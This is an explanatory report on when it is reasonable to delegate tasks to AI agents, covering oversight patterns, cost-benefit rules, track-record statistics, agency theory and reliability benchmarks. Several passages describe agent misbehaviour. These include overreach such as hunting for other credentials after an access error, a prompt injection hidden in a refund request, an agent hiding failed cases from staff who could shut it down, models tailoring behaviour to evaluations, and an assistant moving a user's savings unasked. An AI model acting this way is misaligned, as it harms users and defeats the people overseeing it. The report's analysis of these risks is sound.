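# Trust in AI agents: what would make it reasonable for non-experts and organisations to delegate to them

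## What delegating to an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or paying a bill. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, uses much the same definition. A chatbot only returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, explains that a chatbot can draft an email, while an agent can find the relevant information, write the email and send it. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does no harm until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent may already have made a wrong payment by the time anyone notices the mistake.

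Delegation means giving an agent a task together with the authority to act on it. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), stresses that delegation assigns responsibility as well as dividing up work, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome. The paper lists eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it. Two matter a great deal to people without technical training. Verifiability is how hard and costly it is to check the result. Reversibility is how far anyone can undo the effects. For example, a draft email can be undone, but not one sent to someone outside the organisation.

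By late 2026, anyone can get an agent for household errands. Meta unveiled one called Muse in September, which the company says can send emails, book travel, sell a car and make payments (Revell, 2026, *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*). *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* (CBS News, late November 2026) describes a San Francisco executive coach whose agent returns online purchases. It got $250 back for her and booked an appointment with her electric company, which she said saved about 40 minutes. Some businesses refuse to deal with such agents. United Airlines, for example, has banned them from booking flights for customers (Stoltz, 2026, *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*).

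### Two tasks from instruction to result

Suppose a traveller connects an assistant to an email account and to an airline account with a saved card, then writes, "Keep my inbox in order, and if anything happens to Friday's flight, sort it out." Before the agent does anything, the traveller can check how much access the task needs. An assistant that only sorts mail, for example, does not need access to a card. Bhatia, who let an agent manage email and track flights for a month, found it very useful but worried about privacy.

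The agent files newsletters and flags a bill. Mistakes at this stage are easy to undo, since the traveller can find a misfiled message and move it back. On Thursday the airline cancels the flight. The agent reads the notice, searches for alternatives and proposes a plan to take the 7:40 on another airline, claim a refund for the cancelled flight and tell the hotel. The traveller can check the plan, and in some visions of the product that is the last check. Glenn Fogel, chief executive of the travel company Booking Holdings, has imagined an assistant that would rebook the trip, refund the cancelled leg and order a rental car after a single "yes" (Fortune, 2026). A traveller who says yes at that point approves an outline that doesn't yet include the fare conditions or the wording of the message to the hotel.

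The next step is payment. In Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI Turns Searches to Sales*, a reporter watched the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser book a flight on Southwest's website. It selected the fare class, filled in the reporter's details and, as the reporter had asked, paused for confirmation before paying with the card on file. Correcting a wrong date is free before payment but may incur a cancellation fee afterwards.

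The message to the hotel is worse in one respect, because nobody can take it back once it is sent. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students hand five everyday tasks to an agent. The students trusted the agent least with sending an email to a professor, and this was the task where they most wanted it to ask first. They did not react this way to a task with higher stakes whose result they could verify.

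Finally, the agent reports that everything is done. The traveller can read the report, or open the airline's confirmation and compare the name, date and price with the request. The confirmation is better evidence because the report comes from the same system that may have made a mistake.

A shop that uses an agent for refund requests writes its instructions once, as a policy. It might tell the agent to refund broken goods, and unopened goods returned within 30 days, up to $200, and to pass everything else to staff. The agent then handles hundreds of cases without the policy's author being involved. For example, when a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, compares the case with the policy, and pays the refund, refuses it or passes the case to staff. Then it writes to the customer and logs what it did.

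Before launch, staff can test the agent on old cases whose right answers they know. After launch, they can hold payments above a set amount until a person approves them, and they can read a sample of closed cases. The review rate is the share of cases that the shop sends to a person, and a higher rate costs more in wages. The shop also has to decide which cases to read, because some of the agent's mistakes are harder to notice than others. A wrongful payment shows up in the accounts, but a customer whom the agent wrongly turned away may just shop elsewhere. That customer bears the loss without having chosen to deal with an agent.

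### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on an agent when they would lose something if it failed. Reliance is the act of using the agent or accepting its work, however the person feels about it. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the agent that make it sensible to depend on it.

In practice, people's trust in an AI agent may not match how much they use it or whether it deserves their trust. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers can build a safe system but cannot program people to trust it, because people form their impressions from whatever cues they have. Some people report that they trust an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because the risk worries them. Conversely, participants in one cross-cultural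 study said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet they revised their judgements about equally after advice from either. A survey of how much people trust agents is therefore weak evidence of how much they will use them, and no evidence of whether the agents deserve that trust. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) adds that much of the research on trust and reliance used tasks such as image classification or operating autonomous vehicles, which are very different from handling someone's correspondence.

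Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well the agent performs the task at hand. It is specific to the task because an agent that sorts mail well may misread fare conditions. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a stricter definition from older research on automation, in which trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. Someone who trusts a booking agent because of an advertisement may happen to trust a good agent about the right amount, but that trust won't fall when an update makes the agent worse. Researchers therefore tend to test calibration by varying how trustworthy a system is and measuring whether people's reliance changes with it.

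Many philosophers would object to applying the word "trust" to a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry explains that most of them regard trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. Annette Baier tied it to betrayal. A broken alarm clock may disappoint its owner, but it has not betrayed anyone.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. On Ryan's account, trust between people involves confidence that the other person will do something, belief in their competence, and vulnerability to what they do. It also involves the possibility of betrayal and an expectation that the other person will act from goodwill or a sense of obligation. The first three conditions can hold for an AI system. But the system has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility, so Ryan concludes that it can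 neither betray anyone nor act from the right motive. A "rational" account of trust ignores motive and treats trust as a prediction about what the other party will do. AI fits that account, but Ryan argues that the account describes reliance rather than trust.

Everett and colleagues reply that even if the philosophers are right about the concept, people may still treat AI systems as things they can trust, and the evidence suggests that they do. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Although the finding does not refute Ryan, who would call this misplaced trust, it does show that the attitude exists and needs studying. People can be willing to depend on something that is incapable of betraying them, so the question of when to delegate can be examined without settling this dispute. But as Ryan warns, talk of trustworthy AI can still draw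 attention away from the people who build and deploy it. If a shop's agent refuses valid refunds, the shop is responsible, and perhaps its supplier is too.

### Four ways an agent goes wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of the company's coding agent, sorts dangerous actions into four kinds by cause. Each kind has a counterpart in the errands above.

- **Overreach:** the agent pursues the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. Asked to tidy the inbox, it deletes three years of old mail.
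- **Honest mistake:** the agent gets the facts or the consequences wrong. It cancels the return flight too, because both flights share a booking reference.
- **Planted instructions,** or prompt injection: text in something the agent reads redirects it. A refund request contains a hidden line ordering the maximum payment, and the agent pays.
- **Aims of its own,** or misalignment: the agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it. It hides failed cases from the staff who could switch it off.

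Overreach is hard to catch because it looks like ordinary problem-solving. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit an access error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. Vague requests also make overreach hard to tell from an honest mistake. When an agent was told to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers, it picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though the job could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic wrote in early 2026 that it was not currently seeing agents pursue aims of their own in practice, and that it evaluates every model it releases for this behaviour.

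The company's defence is to block the dangerous action, whatever its cause. Someone deciding whether to delegate still has reason to care about the cause, because a more precise instruction makes the agent less likely to overreach but does little against an attacker who writes their own instructions into a refund request.

### Patterns of oversight

Oversight is any arrangement that lets a person check, correct or stop an agent. It can partly replace trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that the more closely people monitor and constrain someone, the less they may be said to trust them. Six patterns of oversight are common, and most products combine several.

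| Pattern | In the flight example | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | The traveller agrees to the 7:40, the refund claim and the message | Details that the agent settles later |
| Approving each action | The agent asks before every search, payment and message | Requests that the traveller approves without reading |
| Standing rules | The traveller allows all searches in advance and forbids spending over $300 | Situations that nobody foresaw |
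| Automated review | A second model allows or blocks each action | Actions that the second model misjudges |
| Watching and interrupting | The traveller follows along and stops the agent when something looks wrong | Mistakes that look right, or happen too fast |
| Checking at the end | The traveller compares the confirmation with the request | Harm that nobody can undo |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines these patterns. A built-in list lets it take steps that change nothing, such as reading a file, without asking, and users can add their own standing rules. By default, it originally asked for approval before running commands or modifying files, but Anthropic found that people who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop paying close attention.

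Anthropic's alternative is automated review, which it calls auto mode. A second model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot lead it to a bad decision. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the system stops and refers the decision to a person. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans since 14 August 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Users on those plans who want to approve each action now have to choose that setting.

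An agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. Anthropic counts this as a form of oversight but cautions that its agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Why non-experts are badly placed to judge

Most of these patterns end with a person judging whether something the agent has proposed or done is acceptable, which a non-expert often cannot do. When a coding agent asks permission to run commands, a user who cannot read them can only guess. Seeing the finished work may not help either. Pochampally and colleagues cite a study by Virk and Liu in which non-programmers frequently missed critical flaws in AI-generated code analyses, even after an explicit warning that the AI makes mistakes.

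Plans in plain language are easier to read, and their quality matters. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) describes an experiment in which 248 people used an agent for daily tasks such as booking flights and paying online. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out affected both how much people trusted the agent and how well calibrated that trust was. But judging whether a plan is good takes some knowledge of the task, and people may have delegated the task to avoid needing that knowledge.

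Agents give users little help in judging how far to trust them. Tomašev and colleagues observe that calibrated trust requires either an accurate mental picture of how a system performs or performance information that people can interpret, and that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people try two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, on deliberately simple tasks. The participants mostly succeeded and were generally impressed, but the agents' abilities did not match their expectations, and the agents acted as though users already trusted them without first showing that they deserved it.

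Past experience could fill the gap if there were enough of it, but a household may need to rebook a flight only once or twice a year. If an agent botches one rebooking in five, it still has about an even chance of getting the first three right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), so the traveller learns very little from three good results. The shop is better able to judge an agent's work on refunds, because it collects hundreds of comparable cases and employs people who can recognise a right answer. When the shop asks an agent to repair its website, it is in much the same position as the traveller.

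## Theory: when handing over a task is worth the risk

Someone who cannot judge an agent's work in advance can still ask whether the likely saving covers the likely loss. Six quantities decide it, all in one unit. Dollars will do if the traveller puts a price on their time. The values here are illustrative:

- T, the cost of doing the task oneself: $30
- k, the cost of instructing the agent and checking its work: $5
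- s, the agent's success rate: 95%
- d, the chance that the check catches an error: 60%
- F, the cost of fixing an error that the check catches: $10
- L, the loss from an error that the check misses: $400

Delegating saves T − k. Against that saving stand the errors that slip through, with probability (1−s)(1−d), and the errors that the traveller catches and has to repair, with probability (1−s)d. So delegate if

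T − k > (1−s)(1−d)L + (1−s)dF

For Friday's flight, the saving is $25. The agent gets 5% of rebookings wrong and the traveller fails to notice two in five of those errors, so 2% of rebookings end in a $400 loss, an average of $8 per rebooking. Repairs add 30 cents. The right side comes to $8.30, which is less than the saving, so the traveller should delegate.

Now suppose the flight is the first leg of a $5,000 trip that a wrong booking would ruin. The right side rises to $100.30, so the traveller should book the flight personally. But if they catch 95% of errors by comparing the name, date and airport with the airline's own confirmation, the right side falls to about $13 and delegating makes sense again.

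The agent is equally good in all three cases. With the weaker check, its success rate would have to rise from 95% to almost 99% to justify delegating the $5,000 trip. The traveller can't improve the agent, but anyone can check a booking by reading the confirmation. Being able to undo a mistake also helps. If the airline allows free cancellation for a day, a traveller who finds an error that evening has to search again but doesn't lose the money spent on the trip.

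Better checks usually take longer, though. In the $5,000 case, the careful check is worth making only if it adds less than about $12 to k. When checking takes as long as doing the task, no success rate is high enough to justify delegating it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest splitting a task until somebody can verify each piece. The traveller could ask for three options, then a booking, then a draft message to the hotel, instead of telling the agent to "sort it out".

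One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* offers a simpler rule, measured in hours. It draws on GDPval, an OpenAI study in which tasks took experts seven hours on average and checking the AI's work took one hour. Judges rated the output of GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, as equal to or better than the expert's 72% of the time. Someone who tries the AI first and redoes the failures by hand would save about three hours per task. In the terms above, this assumes d = 1 and F = T, meaning the checker catches every bad result and starts again. That is a fair assumption for expert judges. A non-expert who misses bad results would appear to save even more time, because the calculation leaves out L.

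### Fallible people and imperfect agents

The comparison so far assumes that the person makes no mistakes. Let h be the chance that someone doing the task alone makes an error and doesn't notice. Doing it oneself then costs T + hL. A tired traveller rebooking the $5,000 trip on a phone might have an h of 2%, which brings the cost to $130. Delegating with the weaker check costs $105.30, including k, so the traveller should now delegate. Delegating costs less whenever h is above about 1.5%.

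High stakes alone are therefore no reason to keep a task. As L grows, the time saved matters less and the choice depends increasingly on which route lets fewer errors through. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives a similar result for choosing between an agent and a chatbot. If the agent takes more time and effort to use, it must be more reliable than the chatbot by a margin equal to that extra time and effort divided by the average loss from a failure, so the margin shrinks as the average loss grows. Both calculations treat all errors as equally bad. In practice, a person might mistype a date where an agent cancels both legs of a trip, so L may need a different value for each.

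In an organisation, the person who decides how carefully to check an AI's work is often not the one who bears the loss if it is wrong. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. In the paper's illustrative settings, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the employee 75%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the employee and 26 to the employer, who gives the employee's effort only 30% of the weight the employee gives it.

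In one example, an employee is bad at spotting the AI's errors and so gains little from checking. Handing the task over unchecked lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. The employee loses 1.4 units as a result but saves up to 5 units of effort, while the employer loses 2.6 units and gets back at most 1.5. If delegating benefits the employee at all, delegating every time is best, so a slight improvement in the AI can move someone from doing all the work by hand to doing none of it. The model implies that, for some workers, a better AI leaves the employer worse off. These results describe idealised rational workers, not real offices, but they show that careless delegation doesn't require laziness or misplaced trust. A shop that lets staff decide how closely to check refunds should expect them to weigh their own losses.

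An agent also doesn't have to share its user's aims exactly. People hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers know more. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone willing to hand an agent *every* decision must expect almost complete agreement with its preferences and beliefs. Delegating only one kind of decision requires much less agreement.

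Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a bet that pays $1 if it rains. A forecaster gives a 60% chance on days when it always rains and 40% on days when it never does. These forecasts are far too close to 50%. Even so, someone who thinks rain is a coin toss does at least as well at any price by letting the forecaster decide whether to bet than by deciding alone, and does better at prices between 40 and 60 cents. The same person would overrule the forecaster on some bets after seeing the forecast. So good reasons for delegating rebookings don't justify delegating everything. They add that an agent may also face decisions its user would never have faced, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. The user's experience of doing the old task is little help in judging those.

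### What a clean track record proves

Of the six quantities, s is often the hardest for an outsider to know. The obvious evidence is the agent's track record. Suppose an agent has handled n independent cases without an error, all similar to the next one. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1−p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is roughly 14% after 20 clean cases and 1% after 300.

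The bound is a pessimistic figure, not a best guess. An agent that handles 20 cases without failing may be nearly perfect, but one that fails one time in ten would also have about a 12% chance of doing so.

The decision rule shows how long an agent's record has to be. For the $5,000 trip, a traveller who catches 60% of errors needs an agent that fails less than about 1.2% of the time, and it takes around 240 cases without a failure to establish that. A traveller who catches 95% can accept a failure rate of up to 9.6%, which takes around 30 such cases to establish. At two rebookings a year, a household would need 120 years to collect 240 cases, so households have to rely on other people's records. A shop with 300 refund requests a month can collect that many within weeks.

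A case should count as "clean" only if somebody checked it and would have noticed a problem. If the shop's staff catch only 60% of errors, finding none in 300 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.7%.

Even a well-checked record can mislead if past cases were easier than future ones. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that the existing test cases for an AI system often do not match the mix it will meet in use. It proposes sorting cases into classes and weighting the results by how often each class will occur. Suppose that 270 of the shop's 300 cases were simple returns and 30 were disputes. The bound for disputes is then about 10%, rather than the 1% for all 300 cases. The shop will have this problem whenever it starts the agent on easy cases and later adds harder ones. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could also inflate its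 own reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

Linked failures also weaken the evidence. If 200 of the 300 requests concerned the same faulty kettle, they tested one judgement 200 times. Linked failures also make future losses larger, because an agent that misreads a rule will misread it for every customer until someone intervenes. An automated reviewer built on the same model may misread the rule in the same way, and the shop's real d would then be lower than it looks.

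After a model update, the shop's record is of a different agent from the one it now uses. The shop can still test the new version on the old cases before letting it pay anyone.

Rare large losses are the hardest to rule out. An error that happens once in 1,000 cases and costs $100,000 adds an average of $100 to the cost of each case, yet there is a 74% chance that it would not appear in 300 cases. The shop can't afford a record long enough to reveal such an error reliably, so it has to limit L directly, for example by denying the agent access to any account that holds that much money.

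Tomašev and colleagues raise a further problem with test records, citing experiments in which advanced models detected that they were being evaluated, or tailored their behaviour to the evaluation. If an agent can tell a test from real work, its success in the test may not carry over.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes a more basic objection to borrowing formulas from reliability engineering. Those formulas require a clear definition of failure, a known mix of demands and a limited set of operating conditions, and agents built on language models currently have none of these. The objection is strong for a personal assistant told to "sort it out", but weaker for the refund agent, because the shop's policy defines most failures, its past requests show the mix of demands, and the shop controls which tools the agent can use. The 3/n bound is most useful for narrow, repetitive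 work, and even there it depends on that mix staying the same.

### Hidden quality and hidden action

Economists have long studied delegation between people as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal depends on an agent who knows more about the work and may want something different. Before hiring someone, an employer cannot see how good the candidate is (hidden quality), and so may end up with the worse candidates (adverse selection). Afterwards, the employer cannot see how the employee does the work (hidden action), so the employee can cut corners or take risks at the employer's expense (moral hazard). *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies this theory to AI.

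Users of AI agents face both problems. They may not know whether a general assistant can manage a specialised task, and may not be able to tell afterwards whether it did. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) adds that vague instructions make this worse, because they leave the agent to decide much of how the task is done.

The usual remedies are signals, monitoring, bonds and liability. A signal is something that a good candidate can obtain more easily than a bad one, such as a professional qualification. For agents, Tomašev and colleagues propose a portfolio of signed credentials, each certifying one skill, such as translating legal documents. This could work, but an agent's credential may become outdated much faster than a lawyer's degree, because the provider can replace the underlying model overnight.

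*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that monitoring is the standard answer to hidden action. In one respect, monitoring suits software better than people, because a shop can log everything its agent does and run the same case again, which it cannot do with a clerk. But Kolt warns that agents may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, and that a second AI can keep up but is open to the same failures as the agent it watches. Kolt also objects that monitoring identifies problems without preventing them. That is true of a log that someone reads afterwards, but not of a reviewer that blocks a payment before it goes out.

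A bond is money that the agent's side loses if the work is bad. Tomašev and colleagues describe a scheme in which the agent puts down a deposit before starting. The system treats the task as successful unless the user challenges it within a set period, and the agent loses its deposit if the challenge succeeds. Kolt explains that such penalties fit software poorly because they work through self-interest, and an agent does not by default care about money or reputation. Training an agent to want money of its own could give it a conflict of interest with its user. A deposit can still compensate the user, and it gives the company behind the agent a reason to improve the agent.

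Liability works in the same way, because the people and companies behind an agent can pay damages and want to avoid doing so. Liability is harder to assign when a traveller's assistant hires a second agent, which hires a third. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", which are set points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authorisation.

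Kolt argues that incentives often target the wrong problem. A disloyal chief executive lacks the right motive, whereas a customer service agent that misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar case lacks competence. On this view, the company needs tests and limits more than rewards. But the motives of the agent's maker still matter. Kolt notes that for-profit companies build the most advanced agents, and that an agent might use a customer's confidential information for marketing. A traveller has more reason to ask whether the booking agent's maker earns a commission from certain airlines than whether the agent itself is greedy.

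Some lawyers doubt that the comparison with human agents holds. Writing on the legal site Jotwell, a reviewer of Kolt's article asks whether "loyalty" and "conflicts of interest" are the right words for software, or whether the real trouble is sloppy prompts and bad programming. *AI Agents are not ready* finds the analogy hard to sustain because agency in human society requires the agent's consent and a principal who keeps a right of control. These objections weaken the case for giving software the legal duties of a human agent. They matter less to the economic theory, because a buyer who cannot see an agent's quality or actions has the same problem whether the agent fails because of a conflict of interest or bad programming.

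One remedy, which Tomašev and colleagues call graduated authority, doesn't depend on the agent having any motive. An agent with little reputation gets spending caps and mandatory oversight, then more freedom as its record grows. The shop could start with a $50 limit on refunds and raise it after 300 cases without a problem, provided those cases included the kind the shop is about to hand over.

### Whether good odds are enough

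The discussion so far concerns the odds of a good outcome. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu argues that delegating to an agent can be illegitimate even if the agent is perfectly reliable. Mateescu proposes five conditions for legitimate delegation, shown here with examples from the shop.

| Condition | Question to ask | How the refund agent could fail it |
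|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Can users choose what they delegate, and change their minds? | A default setting lets it refuse claims, which the owner never agreed to |
| Bounded scope | Does the agent's authority have clear limits? | It starts offering discounts to angry customers |
| Intelligible oversight | Can users reconstruct what it did and why? | Its log records "refused" without the reason |
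| Contestability | Can users interrupt, challenge or reverse its actions? | The owner finds a wrong decision but has no way to reverse it |
| Preservation of practical capacities | Can people still supervise and judge the work? | After a year, no one on the staff can assess a damaged kettle |

Someone who cared only about the odds would also want much of this list, because a spending limit caps L, a readable log raises d, and being able to reverse a decision turns a large L into a small F. This leaves open whether anything else on the list matters once the odds are good.

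People can object to an action they didn't authorise even when it benefits them. Suppose the traveller's assistant notices that their savings earn almost no interest and moves the money to a better account. The odds are excellent and the traveller gains $200, but they can still object that nobody asked them. *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* (2026) builds a theory on this reaction. It proposes that users judge an agent partly by "delegation fidelity", meaning whether it kept to the goals, limits and permissions they believe they set. The theory still needs testing, and even if people do react this way, that would not show they are right to.

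There is a good reason to think they are. The rule depends on L, and only the traveller knows that they need the savings on Monday to pay a deposit. An agent that acts whenever its own estimate looks favourable has also decided what counts as a loss. The agent could allow for its ignorance by raising L, which would help with problems it can foresee. But the simplest way for it to learn what the traveller would mind is to ask them, which is also how it gets authority to act.

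Being able to contest a decision matters most when the loss falls on someone else. Suppose the refund agent saves the shop $6 per request and wrongly refuses one valid $60 claim in every 100 requests. Even if the shop counts the customer's loss in full, the expected harm is 60 cents per request, so the rule clearly favours delegation. But the shop still owes that customer $60, however much it saves on the other 99 requests, so the customer needs a way to reach a person who can overturn the refusal. If five customers in 100 appeal and each appeal takes $10 of staff time, appeals cost the shop 50 cents per request.

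Mateescu's conditions are too narrow because they protect only the user who delegates. The shop's owner could meet all five and still leave the refused customer with no way to appeal. Whoever hears the appeal also needs the power to change the decision. Tomašev and colleagues warn of "moral crumple zones", in which an organisation puts a human in the process to take the blame without giving them meaningful control over the outcome.

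The last condition, preserving people's capacities, is harder to defend as a general requirement. Many people have an accountant do their tax returns and never learn to do them, and this is generally considered legitimate. Mateescu accepts that delegation is often necessary, but cites a survey of 666 people in which those who used AI tools more often did worse on critical thinking. That correlation doesn't establish that AI use caused the difference, and the survey did not study delegation to agents.

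The condition makes more sense as a warning about d. People who stop doing a task may get worse at noticing when someone else does it badly. If the careful traveller's catch rate fell from 95% to 80%, the expected loss on the $5,000 trip would rise from about $13 to about $50, twice what delegating saves. The traveller would probably not realise, because they wouldn't know about the errors they missed until one ruined a trip. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some of the tasks that an agent could do, to keep their skills up. The shop's staff, for example, could decide a few refund requests each week before seeing the agent's answer.

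## Benchmark tests: why a high score does not mean a dependable agent

Households have to judge agents largely by tests that other people have run. Many published tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of grading the results. This lets anyone compare agents on the same work.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes how one benchmark, τ-bench, tests customer service agents. Each task includes a simulated customer with a request (such as an earlier flight), a database of bookings, and rules about what the agent may do. The agent talks to the customer, looks up bookings and changes them. At the end, a program compares the database with the state it should be in, and the agent passes only if the two match.

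Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built 507 tasks of this kind around everyday business work. In a typical task, a customer wants a refund for part of an order. The agent has to find the right item, check that the policy allows a refund, get any missing confirmation and change only that record. The simulated customer keeps some facts back until the agent asks for them. The agent fails if it refunds the right item but also alters somebody else's order. Many failed attempts ended without an error message after the software had accepted the agent's changes, so a shop owner glancing at the log would have seen nothing wrong.

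### What an average hides

The main benchmark score is usually the average success rate, the share of attempts that passed. Two agents can both score 90% even if one succeeds 90% of the time on every task and the other always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks solved at least once in eight attempts | almost 100% | 90% |
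| Tasks solved eight times out of eight | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding on all eight attempts is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Researchers call this figure pass^8. The similar-looking pass@8 is the chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. To measure outcome consistency, researchers calculate (2p−1)² for each task, where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and average the results over all tasks. The score is 1 if each task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds half the time.

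If the shop handles 300 refund requests a month, either agent will get about 30 wrong. But suppose B's errors are all in the 30 disputes over damaged goods, while A's are random. Staff can take over the disputes, and B will handle the other 270 requests correctly. With A, staff could take over any 30 requests and would still expect about 27 errors among the rest.

B's advantage depends on somebody recognising which tasks it will fail. A traveller who delegates one rebooking without knowing which tasks those are runs a 10% risk of failure with either agent. A is the better choice where errors are easy to spot and undo, because a second attempt will probably succeed, whereas B will fail the same task every time.

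Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. Li and colleagues had 18 models attempt every task 20 times, and in their results from August 2026, two models looked much like the pair above. GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3% and Kimi-K3 57.4%, but Astra solved 46.9% of the tasks on all 20 attempts, while Kimi-K3 solved 17.6%. So about four-fifths of Astra's successes came on tasks it never got wrong, compared with less than a third of Kimi-K3's. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 66.5%, but solved 47.5% of the tasks every time, hardly more than Astra.

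Failures can be just as regular. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, includes one class of task on which 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right, and the best agent did so on only 11% of the tasks. Trying again is little help on these tasks, but a user could learn to avoid failures that cluster in one class.

### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and four colleagues at Princeton University set out to measure what an average score leaves out. They took four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have to know how a system fails as well as how often. They divided these dimensions into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

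| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Choice of actions | Whether attempts use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| | Order of actions | Whether attempts take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether attempts cost about the same in time and money |
| Robustness | Faults | How much of the success rate survives when tools time out or return errors |
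| | Environment | How much survives a change of date format or field name |
| | Wording | How much survives a rephrased request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence |
| | Discrimination | Whether it reports more confidence in its successes than in its failures |
| | Brier score | How far its confidence is from the result, which reflects both of the above |
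| Safety | Compliance | The share of attempts that break no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

The Princeton researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. Where a model had a setting for randomness, the researchers set it to zero, so any remaining variation came from sources such as the load on the provider's servers.

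The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and half-sentences that real people type. In another round, each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. A language model read the transcripts and judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious any violations were.

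### What the Princeton tests found

Over 24 months of model releases, success rates rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's structured customer service tasks make it easier for agents to behave consistently, though they don't rule out other explanations.

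Their online dashboard breaks the results down by model. The τ-bench figures below date from June 2026, and companies have released stronger models since. The figures for the two Google models come from Princeton's *Provider* page, and the others come from *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model and release date | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Wording | Calibration | Discrimination | Compliance |
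|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, the success rate nearly quadrupled, but outcome consistency rose by only 0.07. This comparison slightly understates the newer model's improvement, because the measure counts failing the same task every time as consistent, and such failures account for much of Claude 3 Haiku's score of 0.76. Users still gain, since newer models consistently succeed at tasks that older ones consistently failed.

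Even so, the newer scores leave plenty of uncertainty. When an agent attempts a task five times, the task scores 0.36 for consistency if one result differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the results split three to two. GPT-5.5's score of 0.83 therefore means that it had mixed results on between 18% and 27% of the airline tasks. On GAIA its outcome consistency was only 0.60, which implies mixed results on 42% to 63% of the tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows outcome consistency ranging from 0.58 to 0.84 across all 15 models.

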